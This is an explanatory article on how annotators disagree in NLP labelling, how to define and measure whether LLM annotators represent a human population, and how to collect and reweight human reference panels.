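# Training language models on diverse perspectives, and measuring how well LLM annotators represent people

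## What annotators do and why their disagreement matters

Annotators label data so that researchers can use it to train or test a computer model. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, the data are usually short texts such as tweets, forum comments or a chatbot's replies. An annotator reads each text and records a judgment about it, such as whether it is offensive, ironic or safe to show to a child. Annotators can be experts, students or crowd workers who earn a small sum per item. A growing number are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

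People who label the same text often give different answers. The standard practice is to treat the most common answer as correct (the "ground truth" or "gold label") and discard the rest. This does little harm when labeling whether a photograph contains a bird, but it is more doubtful when labeling whether a joke is hateful. Over the past decade, some researchers have worked on keeping the other answers.

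### One comment, ten annotators

Suppose ten people read a comment. Six call it offensive and four do not. Majority vote gives the comment a single category, "offensive", which is called a hard label. The comment would have received the same label if all ten had called it offensive, so anyone who later trains a model on the label cannot tell a close case from an obvious one.

A soft label gives a probability for each category, here 0.6 for offensive and 0.4 for not offensive. It shows how the annotators split but not who gave which answer. A dataset needs disaggregated labels to show that, meaning all ten answers, each tied to the annotator who gave it. If the six were women and the four were men, only disaggregated labels, along with each annotator's gender, would show it. Anyone can compute the soft and hard labels from the ten answers later, but nobody can work out who gave which answer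 from the soft or hard label alone.

The hard label can also change from one panel to the next. If 60% of a large population would call the comment offensive, a new random panel of ten will produce an "offensive" majority only about 63% of the time. It will tie about 20% of the time and produce a "not offensive" majority the remaining 17%.

Annotators disagree on many items in real datasets. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. The workers disagreed on most comments. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. A comment that seven of ten workers considered an attack gets the soft label [0.3, 0.7] and the hard label [0, 1]. A model trained on soft labels predicts the fraction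 of annotators who would see an attack, while a model trained on hard labels predicts the probability that most of them would.

*Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems* (Muscato, 2025) lists four datasets that researchers use to study disagreement, each with three to eight annotators per text. All the annotators agreed on 86% of the texts in a collection of abusive conversations with chatbots, but on only 42% of those in a collection of offensive language.

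Majority vote also represents some annotators better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares each annotator's own answers with the majority's across eight tasks. For labelling joy, the majority matched most annotators about equally well. For sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), it had very low agreement with around a third of them, more than 450 people. Some of those people were presumably careless or had misread the task, rather than holding a minority opinion, but such mistakes seem unlikely to account for a third of the pool.

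### Where the labels go

The oldest use of human labels is to train classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. A website might use one to flag abusive comments for its moderators. Wulczyn and colleagues built theirs because Wikipedia had 63 million discussion comments, too many for crowd workers to read.

For chat models, developers collect a different kind of label. They show annotators two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce more responses like the preferred ones. If six annotators prefer a cautious refusal and four prefer a frank answer, a developer who keeps only the majority's choice pushes the model towards refusal for everybody. The form of the question also matters. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that ratings on a scale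 and choices between pairs capture related but distinct judgments.

Researchers also use human labels to evaluate finished models, by asking people to rate their output. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main NLP venues between 2018 and 2025, and found that these evaluation tasks multiplied after 2022. They also found that researchers describe them less fully than tasks that build datasets, often leaving out how they recruited, trained or paid the annotators. Across all uses, researchers reported annotators' training for only 18.7% of tasks and their language proficiency for 24%. So readers often know very little about the people whose ratings support a claim that one model is better than another.

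Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an LLM annotator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details from the 1,603 papers in their audit. They first checked that it agreed with their consensus reference labels about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (79.9% against 79.2%).

Researchers have turned to LLM annotators mostly because they cost less. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes large-scale manual annotation as "often costly, slow, and inconsistent across annotators". In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on several labelling tasks at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per item. Haman also tested 59 models on sorting posts about academic research into five categories, such as praise,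 critique and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97–99% of the time, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

The posts behind those figures were synthetic, and Haman assigned a reference label only where three leading LLMs all agreed, with a human check afterwards. The benchmark therefore leaves out contested texts like the six-to-four comment. It is good evidence that cheap models can handle clear cases, but it provides almost no evidence of how they label texts that reasonable people disagree about.

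Researchers have mostly been enthusiastic about LLM annotation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers 93 papers on its use in computational social science. Only eight argue against it, and a large fraction recommend it without rigorous validation of the model.

Keeping a person in the annotation process does not fully restore human judgment. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking a model's labels. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible label than to make the effort to disagree with it. Haman cites an experiment on subjective tasks in which showing annotators an LLM's suggestions changed the distribution of their answers, which can inflate the model's measured performance when those answers are used as the test set.

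### From noise to information

The traditional view treats annotators as imperfect instruments that all measure the same thing. Its most careful version is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which Xu and Jurgens describe as the origin of a family of models. It assumes that each text has one true but hidden label, estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, and weights their answers accordingly. The four dissenters in the example might count for more than the six if they had been more reliable on other texts. But the method still attributes any departure from the true label to error.

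*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) challenged the assumption that each example has one correct label. Crowd workers were asked which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Workers disagreed about a sentence reporting that, when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from the mention of the shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence does not clearly say so. The disagreement was a fair measure of how vague the sentence was, and a single label would have hidden it. Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the whole pattern of answers, which they called "crowd truth".

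They went further and held that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their experiments don't depend on that claim. One can believe it is simply true that antibiotics cure typhus and still accept that a particular sentence leaves unclear whether they do. They also marked workers who consistently disagreed with everyone else as low quality, so they didn't accept every answer as equally good.

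Six years later, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) gave the approach its usual name, perspectivism, and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey, sets out the sense of these terms now common in NLP. Weak perspectivism means collecting and analysing disaggregated labels, and strong perspectivism means also using them to train or evaluate models. A team that publishes all ten answers to the comment is weakly perspectivist, and becomes strongly perspectivist if it also uses them to train or test a model.

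Papers define weak perspectivism differently. Under the 2021 paper's definition, a team that collects ten labels and merges them into one by vote can still count as weakly perspectivist. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) goes further and defines the weak form as the belief that a correct answer exists and that disagreement is noise to reduce, which is roughly the view that perspectivism was meant to replace. The survey's definition is easier to apply because it depends on what a team did with its labels.

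Basile and colleagues also wanted to apply perspectivism beyond matters of taste. They point to medicine, where specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer reached a kappa (a chance-corrected agreement score much like alpha) of only 0.25. This example is weaker support than it first appears, because the specialists were presumably uncertain about a fact that a better test might settle, while no test will settle whether a joke is offensive. Both cases are reasons to keep all the labels, but the labels look like the thing one is trying to measure only in the case of the joke.

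Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation", which many researchers now use. It means plausible variation between annotators, whether it comes from ambiguity, uncertainty, real differences of opinion or the existence of several correct answers. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The definition excludes slips of attention, which count as errors. Plank also noted that most papers introducing a method for learning from varied labels still tested it against a single hard label, which treats only one answer as correct.

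### Where disagreement comes from

Annotators can split six to four for quite different reasons, which call for different responses. Xu and Jurgens group these reasons by whether they come from the text, the task or the annotator.

The text may be ambiguous, like the sentence about DDT, or may lack context. This is especially common in short posts, where readers often can't tell whether the writer is joking. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) collect evidence that annotators disagree even on tasks that sound objective, such as labelling parts of speech and deciding which earlier noun a pronoun refers to.

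An experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of the task most clearly. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
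| A question about criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition made no real difference, while detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive because it surveys what people believe, and the guideline approach prescriptive because it asks people to apply one belief someone else wrote down.

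Aroyo and Welty thought such guidelines only make agreement scores look better, by forcing annotators into choices they may not consider valid. Röttger and colleagues argue that the value of the guidelines depends on what the labels are for. A company that must enforce a written content policy needs labels that follow the policy, and in that case disagreement suggests that the guidelines are unclear or that someone misapplied them. The experiment fits both positions. It shows that researchers can produce high agreement by instruction, so a high score on its own is no evidence that people hold the same view. For Röttger and colleagues, the worst outcome is a dataset whose makers never decided whether they wanted labels that follow a policy or labels that record annotators' own views.

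Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did, because they wanted to protect their own neighbourhoods. Xu and Jurgens survey research that found political attitudes, race, age and moral values all correlate with judgments of toxic language. They also warn against relying too heavily on demographics, because group membership does not consistently explain differences in answers on less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are. They also cite a finding that individual annotators were inconsistent with their own answers around 25% of the time across four tasks.

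In each of these cases, the soft label for the comment is the same 0.6 and 0.4. If the text is ambiguous, more context might help, and if the question was vague, a better question will help. If the split is between two groups, neither will remove it, but knowing which group gave which answer is useful. If four people clicked the wrong button, there is nothing to learn from the split. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework for separating these sources of disagreement, and a diagnostic for whether a task is better described by one shared truth or by truths that differ between individuals. Separating a considered view from a slip generally takes more data than most projects collect, such as the same annotator's answer to the same text on another day.

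This raises two questions. The first is whether models trained on every annotator's answers behave more responsibly than models trained on the majority's. Muscato names "more responsible and inclusive models" as the long-term goal of such training, but naming a goal doesn't show that the training achieves it, and testing it requires a definition of "responsible." The second is how to measure whether an LLM annotator's labels match those of a particular human population, which depends on the kind of match one means.

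The questions are connected in evaluation, where another LLM now often judges whether a new model's outputs are more responsible. If that LLM always answers as the six would, a model that has learned to take account of the four may get a lower score for the behaviour its developers wanted. Without human labels to compare against, the developers would have no way of noticing.

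## Deciding what "representative" and "responsible" should mean

Even with human labels to compare against, a developer has to decide what counts as a match. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 70% of the women and 30% of the men find a text offensive, which is 50% overall. An LLM annotator that estimates 50% matches the population as a whole, but its estimate is 20 points too low for women and 20 points too high for men. Whether the model is representative depends on which of several definitions the developer uses.

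### Four ways to match people

For simplicity, let every text x be labeled either "offensive" or "not offensive". Let p(x) be the share of the population that would call x offensive, and let p(x, g) be the share of group g that would, or the group mean. Let y(x, i) be the label person i would give x, and let W(x) be the set of labels a reasonable person could give it.

| Sense of "representative" | What the model must get right | In the example |
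|---|---|---|
| Population match | p(x) for every text | 50% |
| Group match | p(x, g) for every text and group | 70% for women, 30% for men |
| Individual match | y(x, i) for every text and person | Each person's own answer |
| Coverage | W(x) for every text | Both answers, without percentages |

With more than two categories, p(x) becomes a list of probabilities. With ratings on a scale, the group mean becomes an average rating.

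The population share is the average of the group means, weighted by group size, which here is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If a model gives the correct group means and weights, we can calculate the population share from them, but we can't recover the group means from the share, because means of 90% and 10%, or 50% and 50%, would also give 50%. A panel of eight women and two men would overweight women and give an average soft label of 0.62, so a model that matched it would represent the panel but not the population. A claim that a model is representative is therefore incomplete unless it names the population.

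The words "for every text" in the table also matter, because a model can be right on average while being wrong on nearly every text. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews research on LLMs that answer surveys in place of people. The LLMs' average answers often come close to the population's, but they miss much of the range of opinion and much of how opinion varies with demographics. The review also describes a finding that models misrepresent groups inconsistently, favouring different ones depending on the model and the topic. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which matched women's views on one subject will match them on another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) adds that many studies reporting representative models tested only a narrow set of demographics. A study that compared answers only by gender, for example, would miss differences by age.

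A model that predicted every individual's answer correctly would also get the group and population figures right, but a model that predicts only most of them correctly may not. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men find a text offensive, and a model knows only each person's gender. Its best guess is "offensive" for every woman and "not offensive" for every man, which is right for about 70% of people. But these guesses put the group means at 100% and 0%, so each is off by 30 points, which is worse than the model that put everyone at 50%. If the model instead answered "offensive" at random for 70% of women and 30% of men, it would get the group means right, but its accuracy on individuals would fall to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A benchmark that counts only correct guesses about individuals would therefore reward the model for stereotyping people by gender.

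### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the work on chat models uses a different vocabulary, taken from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

Overton pluralism corresponds to coverage. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. They call the set of reasonable answers the Overton window, after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every answer in the window, either as separate responses or combined in one.

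A model is steerably pluralistic if its response faithfully reflects an attribute the user specifies, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. Group match is similar, since a researcher can ask the model how women would judge the text. But 30% of women don't find it offensive, so one answer written "as a woman" can't be faithful to all women. Group match also requires the steered model to give the spread of answers.

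Distributional pluralism corresponds to population match. The model gives each answer as often as members of a named population would.

Sorensen and colleagues define individual match for benchmarks rather than for models. A "jury-pluralistic" benchmark estimates how highly each member of a chosen jury would score a response, then combines the scores into one using a rule called a welfare function. Suppose women would score one response 0.9 and men would score it 0.3, while both would score another response 0.5. Averaging the two groups' scores favors the first response (0.6 against 0.5), but using only the lower score favors the second (0.5 against 0.3). Even if we know every juror's opinion, we still have to decide which rule to use.

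These aims can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If 95% of people hold one view and 5% another, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the rarer view in one reply out of twenty. An Overton-pluralistic model gives it every time or never, depending on whether 5% is enough to make a view reasonable. Somebody has to set that threshold, and setting it too low produces false balance between strong and weak positions. Somebody must also decide which attributes a model can be steered toward, and broad ones can reduce people to stereotypes.

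*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the typology's three kinds of pluralism, and treats personalization as a form of steering. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) turns Overton pluralism into a training objective for a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed a base model, several community-specific models and another model to summarise their answers.

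For an LLM annotator, coverage is the least useful of these aims, because some people would find almost any contested text offensive and others wouldn't. A researcher who wants to know how many people in a country would object needs a population match, and a moderator handling posts about women probably needs a group match. For a chat model, the order is nearly reversed. Distributional pluralism doesn't serve someone very well if they ask for advice on a moral question once and get a single opinion, chosen at random in proportion to its popularity.

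### Splitting "responsible" into claims

The word "responsible" is a bigger problem than "representative", because researchers often use it without measuring anything it might refer to. Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) write in *Embracing Diversity* that learning from diverse annotations contributes to "more responsible models". Their experiment measured accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall), confidence and calibration. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) recommend models that preserve diverse opinions "to promote responsible AI". They measured accuracy, F1, confidence, and the distance between the model's distribution and the annotators'. *Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests prompting instead of training, but it also makes a link to responsible systems and measures F1 and fit to the annotators' distribution.

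A better fit to annotators is worth having and is evidence that a model is representative, but none of these measures shows whether the model does less harm or treats groups more fairly. The two 2025 experiments also discarded every text without a majority label, so that models trained on hard labels could be compared on equal terms. That is a sensible reason, but the discarded texts are the ones where keeping disagreement ought to matter most.

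The problem extends beyond one research group. Frenda and colleagues describe "fairer" models as an aim of the whole approach. Xu and Jurgens conclude that most fairness evaluations in this field "remain descriptive rather than normative", which roughly means that researchers report how results differ between groups without saying which differences would be unacceptable.

"More responsible" could mean at least four things that an experiment might show to be false.

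Testing whether a model's output is less harmful requires a definition of harm, a fixed set of prompts and someone to judge the responses. Some fine-tuning experiments do this for toxicity. A model that matches a population's views can still produce harmful output, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a limitation of distributional pluralism. If 30% of a population endorses a slur, a perfectly matched model will endorse it 30% of the time.

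"Representative" could mean that a model's **error is spread evenly over groups**. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) studies LLMs that predict how real voters would vote, and uses "representation disparity" for cases where a model is reasonably accurate overall but reproduces some groups' preferences less faithfully. For labels, one can average the absolute difference between the model's estimate and the true group mean over all texts, then compare the averages across groups. The 50% model passes this test because it is wrong by 20 points for both women and men. A developer could also close the gap by making the model worse for the group it served best, so the size and direction of the errors need reporting along with the gap. Nobody can calculate a gap for people who are missing from the panel. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on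 ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, who are mostly younger.

By one standard, a responsible model should be less confident where people disagree. Average confidence is a poor test of this because it doesn't show whether confidence falls on the disputed texts. In *Perspectives in Play*, for example, one model trained on soft labels was more confident on average than its majority-vote counterpart on hate speech (97.6% against 93.4%) and less confident on irony (89.4% against 97.9%). Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at disputed texts directly in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using a dataset in which 42.6% of the disagreement was between the labels "hateful" and "offensive". Models trained on hard labels and on soft labels both fell from about 80% accuracy on agreed posts to about 58% on disputed ones. A model with a separate output for each annotator was less accurate,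 with a drop of 28 points, but more responsible by this standard, since its average confidence when wrong on boundary cases was 0.495, against 0.710 for the hard-label model.

To find out whether affected people can accept the process, one would have to ask them whether they knew what the labels were for, whether they could object, and whether they would take part again. Comparing labels cannot test this. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators often get very little context. It cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of crowd workers thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them. Purpose can also change the labels. In another experiment the paper cites, people were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule forbids.

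### Should disagreement be kept?

The simplest argument for keeping disagreement among annotators is that taking a majority vote means making a moral choice without intending to. The vote gives every annotator equal weight, although some know more about a text than others and some will suffer more from a wrong decision. The majority on a crowdsourcing platform also may not be a majority anywhere else. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young.

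They also separate two meanings of "bias" that developers tend to confuse. If the panel's average counts as the truth, anyone far from it is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. A dissenter who belongs to the community under discussion may understand the text better than the rest of the panel, and the average may reflect the panel's prejudice. In that case, a developer who removes outliers to improve quality would remove the best-informed answer.

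Separate answers can show that people weren't in conflict. If one annotator prefers a response because it avoids discrimination and another prefers a different one because it is concise, a third response could satisfy both, but a vote tally would show only a split. Sorensen and colleagues add that many societies value accepting competing perspectives for its own sake, though this doesn't determine which perspectives a particular classifier should learn.

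One objection to preserving disagreement is that some of it comes from prejudice or mistakes. Suppose nine of ten annotators label a slur as hateful, and the tenth doesn't, either because they share the prejudice behind it or because they clicked the wrong button. Majority vote would discard the tenth answer, but a soft label of 0.9 keeps it, and training on many such labels teaches the model that the slur is slightly acceptable.

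The objection is sound, but it is a weak defence of majority voting, which removes a prejudice only when most of the panel doesn't share it. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. On a mostly non-Black panel, voting could turn that tendency into the official label. A soft label would at least preserve the dissent, but soft labels also let in prejudices that only a minority holds. Neither method identifies which answers are prejudiced, so a developer needs some other basis for deciding which to keep. Researchers have offered three main replies.

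### Choosing by purpose

Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing between descriptive and prescriptive annotation based on what the labels are for. A descriptive survey of beliefs should include prejudiced answers, because omitting them would make it inaccurate. Prescriptive guidelines can rule such answers out. Frenda and colleagues place perspectivism firmly on the descriptive side.

People can read and challenge the belief contained in written guidelines, but when a belief emerges from adding up crowd workers' answers, there is no text to challenge. Someone still has to choose the belief that goes into the guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, targeted instructions reduced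 but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

Descriptive annotation is difficult in practice because capturing a representative spread of beliefs about one text takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. One project that came close collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

Many projects need some of each approach. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out that an annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The boundary between reasonable and wrong labels is easy to draw for birds but very hard to draw for hate speech, where researchers often leave it unstated. A developer who chooses an approach by its purpose will know that a boundary is necessary, but will still have to decide where to put it.

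### Weighting the people a text targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a group are typically well placed to judge whether a text demeans that group, because they bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience of it. So if the text in the opening example targets women, the figure that matters most is 70%, not 50%.

Their system predicts which group a text targets, then predicts how annotators from that group would rate its offensiveness. Compared with a model that ignored who the annotators were, it cut the average error in predicting the target group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 4. They suggest using it to flag texts where the targeted group and the majority disagree, so that a human moderator can review them.

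The argument is persuasive for clear cases, but it doesn't settle how large the extra weight should be. Counting women's answers three times as heavily as men's would give the text a score of 60%, and counting only women's would give 70%. It is also less clear how to treat a text stating that one group harms another, as Fleisig, Abebe and Klein acknowledge.

Not every target deserves deference, either. The groups their system identified included racists, alongside Syrians, Brazilians and teenagers. Few people would want racists to decide whether a criticism of racism is offensive. A rule that favours the target therefore also has to specify which targets qualify, and the labels can't settle that.

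People within a group also disagree. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein predict the variance within the target group partly to avoid treating it as if its members all agreed. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* criticises perspectivist research for usually reducing disagreement to a single demographic or social dimension, when people's evaluations depend on several that intersect. An older rural woman and a young urban woman may read a joke very differently, and weighting "women" more heavily could simply amplify whichever of them is easier to recruit. Where a group faces persecution, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely.

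### Separating mistakes from variation

The part of the objection about mistakes has a more technical answer. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of English sentences and explain each label. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still endorsed their own explanation.

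According to the first sentence in one pair, little effort had been made to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuits' presence. According to the second, the Jesuits had helped to convert them. One annotator marked the second as following from the first, with an explanation that had nothing to do with Jesuits, and later rejected that judgment. The label was therefore a mistake by the annotator's own standard, and it could be identified without a vote.

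Across the dataset, the check reduced 878 distinct labels to 749, so about 15% were errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each, which is good evidence that much of the original disagreement was not carelessness. Chew and colleagues later used the same data to estimate each item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators, which was possible because the annotators had returned for a second round.

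The method takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues have tried it only on English inference, with trained annotators, though they expect it to work elsewhere. It also can't filter out prejudice. An annotator who sincerely thinks a slur is harmless will write an explanation, read it a month later and endorse it again. Self-consistency separates slips from beliefs, but it can't show which beliefs a model should act on.

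### Accuracy is not consent

Even if all three replies succeed, the people whose views the labels represent could still be left out. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn that predicting a group's opinions "is no substitute for adequate representation" in data collection, and recommend using such predictions to decide where to ask people. A model could correctly estimate that 70% of women would object to a text without any woman having agreed to let it represent her.

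Political representation illustrates the difference, since a delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee does what seems best for them, even against their immediate wishes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that research on AI representatives usually scores them as delegates, by how closely they reproduce people's stated preferences. But human delegates get their authority from an election, and constituents can remove them. A model that reproduces those preferences with 99% accuracy still has no such authority unless somebody gives it.

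*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) raises the same issue through its results on accuracy. When fewer than 30% of participants had stated their preferences, LLM predictions for the rest gave better estimates of the collective view than the sample alone. Accuracy still varied between citizens, so the thesis raises the questions of who a model is accurate for, under which political conditions, and how people should remain involved in the system. Better predictions can answer the first question and perhaps the second, but people should decide for themselves how they stay involved.

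People may also object to the system itself, and making it more accurate for them does not address that objection. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite the argument that more representative datasets for facial recognition do not address the problem of surveillance.

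## Collecting the human labels to compare against

Whichever kind of match a developer wants, they need to know how people label the texts. This depends on the population, and Inoshita (2026) points out in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that it also depends on the guidelines, the context in which people see the text, and the labels they can choose from. A claim like "60% find this comment offensive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all four.

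### A crowd panel is not a population

To build a probability-based panel of US adults, organisers pick people at random, usually from a list of addresses, and invite them to join. People in an opt-in sample sign themselves up. Many of the annotators in this field come from opt-in crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk.

Pew Research Center (2023) compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based ones, covering 29,937 US adults in total, on 28 variables, such as voting and health, for which good government figures exist. Even after weighting, the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability-based ones. No government publishes figures on how many adults find a given comment offensive, so researchers who recruit from an opt-in platform can't check their error this way. However, opt-in samples make it easier to interview many people from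 small groups, which Pew notes can be particularly costly with a probability-based panel.

Researchers can also set quotas, which fix how many people from each group join the panel. Quotas proportional to the population are suitable when the panel should reflect that population, while equal quotas make it easier to compare groups. Quotas control only the traits they are based on, and sometimes imperfectly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited British and American samples matched to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but still found some skew when they compared the samples with recent census figures.

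### Reweighting a panel

If a panel has the wrong mix of people, a researcher can give each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Take the earlier panel of eight women and two men, drawn from a population with equal numbers of each:

| Group | Share of population | Share of panel | Weight | Would say "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 70% |
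| Men | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 30% |

Without weights, the expected result is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. With weights, the women count as five people and the men as five, which gives the correct 0.5.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Each man supplies a quarter of the result, so one man's wrong click moves the estimate by 25 points. A standard approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 100 / 15.6, or about 6.4, so the ten people give about as much precision as 6.4 equally weighted people would.

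*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on simulated annotators. Half the simulated population was prone to see offence, but only a third of one panel was. Models trained on that panel's labels were about as accurate as models trained on a balanced panel's, but their predicted probabilities were further from the population's. Duplicating the labels of the under-represented annotators fixed this for offensive language. For hate speech, which was rarer, it clearly helped only on the disputed tweets.

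In that simulation, the annotator's type was the only source of systematic disagreement, and the researchers knew everyone's type. In practice, weighting removes bias only if the traits used are related to the labels. If the women on a platform are more used to crude jokes than other women, weighting by gender will leave their answers as unrepresentative as before. Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to identify traits that affect both who takes up annotation work and how they label, then collecting data on those traits from annotators and finding matching figures for the population.

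### Writing the question

Human annotators and the model should get the same question. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that people disagree more on finer rating scales than on yes/no questions, and that item order and fatigue shift their answers.

The rule for combining a rater's answers into one label can matter as much as the wording of the questions. In *DICES Dataset*, a study of chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked each rater 16 safety questions about every conversation and counted the rater's judgment as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". A rater who wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each question, would label a harmless conversation unsafe 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). A model asked only "Is this conversation unsafe?" would be doing a different task, so a mismatch with the human labels might be weak evidence about its judgment.

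### The noise floor

Even a well-chosen panel with a good question is still a sample. Suppose exactly half the population finds a text offensive, and a perfect model therefore answers 50%. If a researcher asks three people, the possible results are:

| Number who say "offensive" | Probability | Share of the sample | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
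| 2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each distance by its probability and adding them up gives 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.25. The perfect model will on average appear to be 25 points wrong. This is the noise floor, and for K raters on an evenly split text it is

Σₖ C(K, k) / 2ᴷ × |k/K − 1/2|,

where k runs from 0 to K and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of K. For larger panels it is close to 0.4/√K, so halving the floor takes four times as many raters.

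| Raters per text | Perfect model (answers 50%) | Model that is 20 points off (answers 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

With three raters per text, a model that is badly wrong looks almost as good as a perfect one. On evenly split texts, any answer between 33% and 67% has the same expected distance, exactly 0.25. Collecting more texts makes the average distance more precise, but even a perfect model would still average 0.25 on these texts.

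The floor is lower for texts that people agree about. If 90% of the population finds a text offensive, the floor with three raters is about 0.15, and if everyone does, it is zero. A dataset built from contested texts therefore has a higher floor and will make every model look worse.

This matters because three to five raters per text is common. *Ex Machina* had at least ten, which is more than usual. Researchers sometimes discard ratings they already have. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) uses texts that had seven to nine ratings each on average and keeps a random three per text, to equalise the numbers before comparing the ratings with models.

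*CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine cognition, reports a human reference alongside its model scores. On text tasks, the reference has a divergence of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for a random baseline. Judged against this reference, Opus has room to improve by about 0.05 rather than the full 0.10.

### Splitting the panel in half

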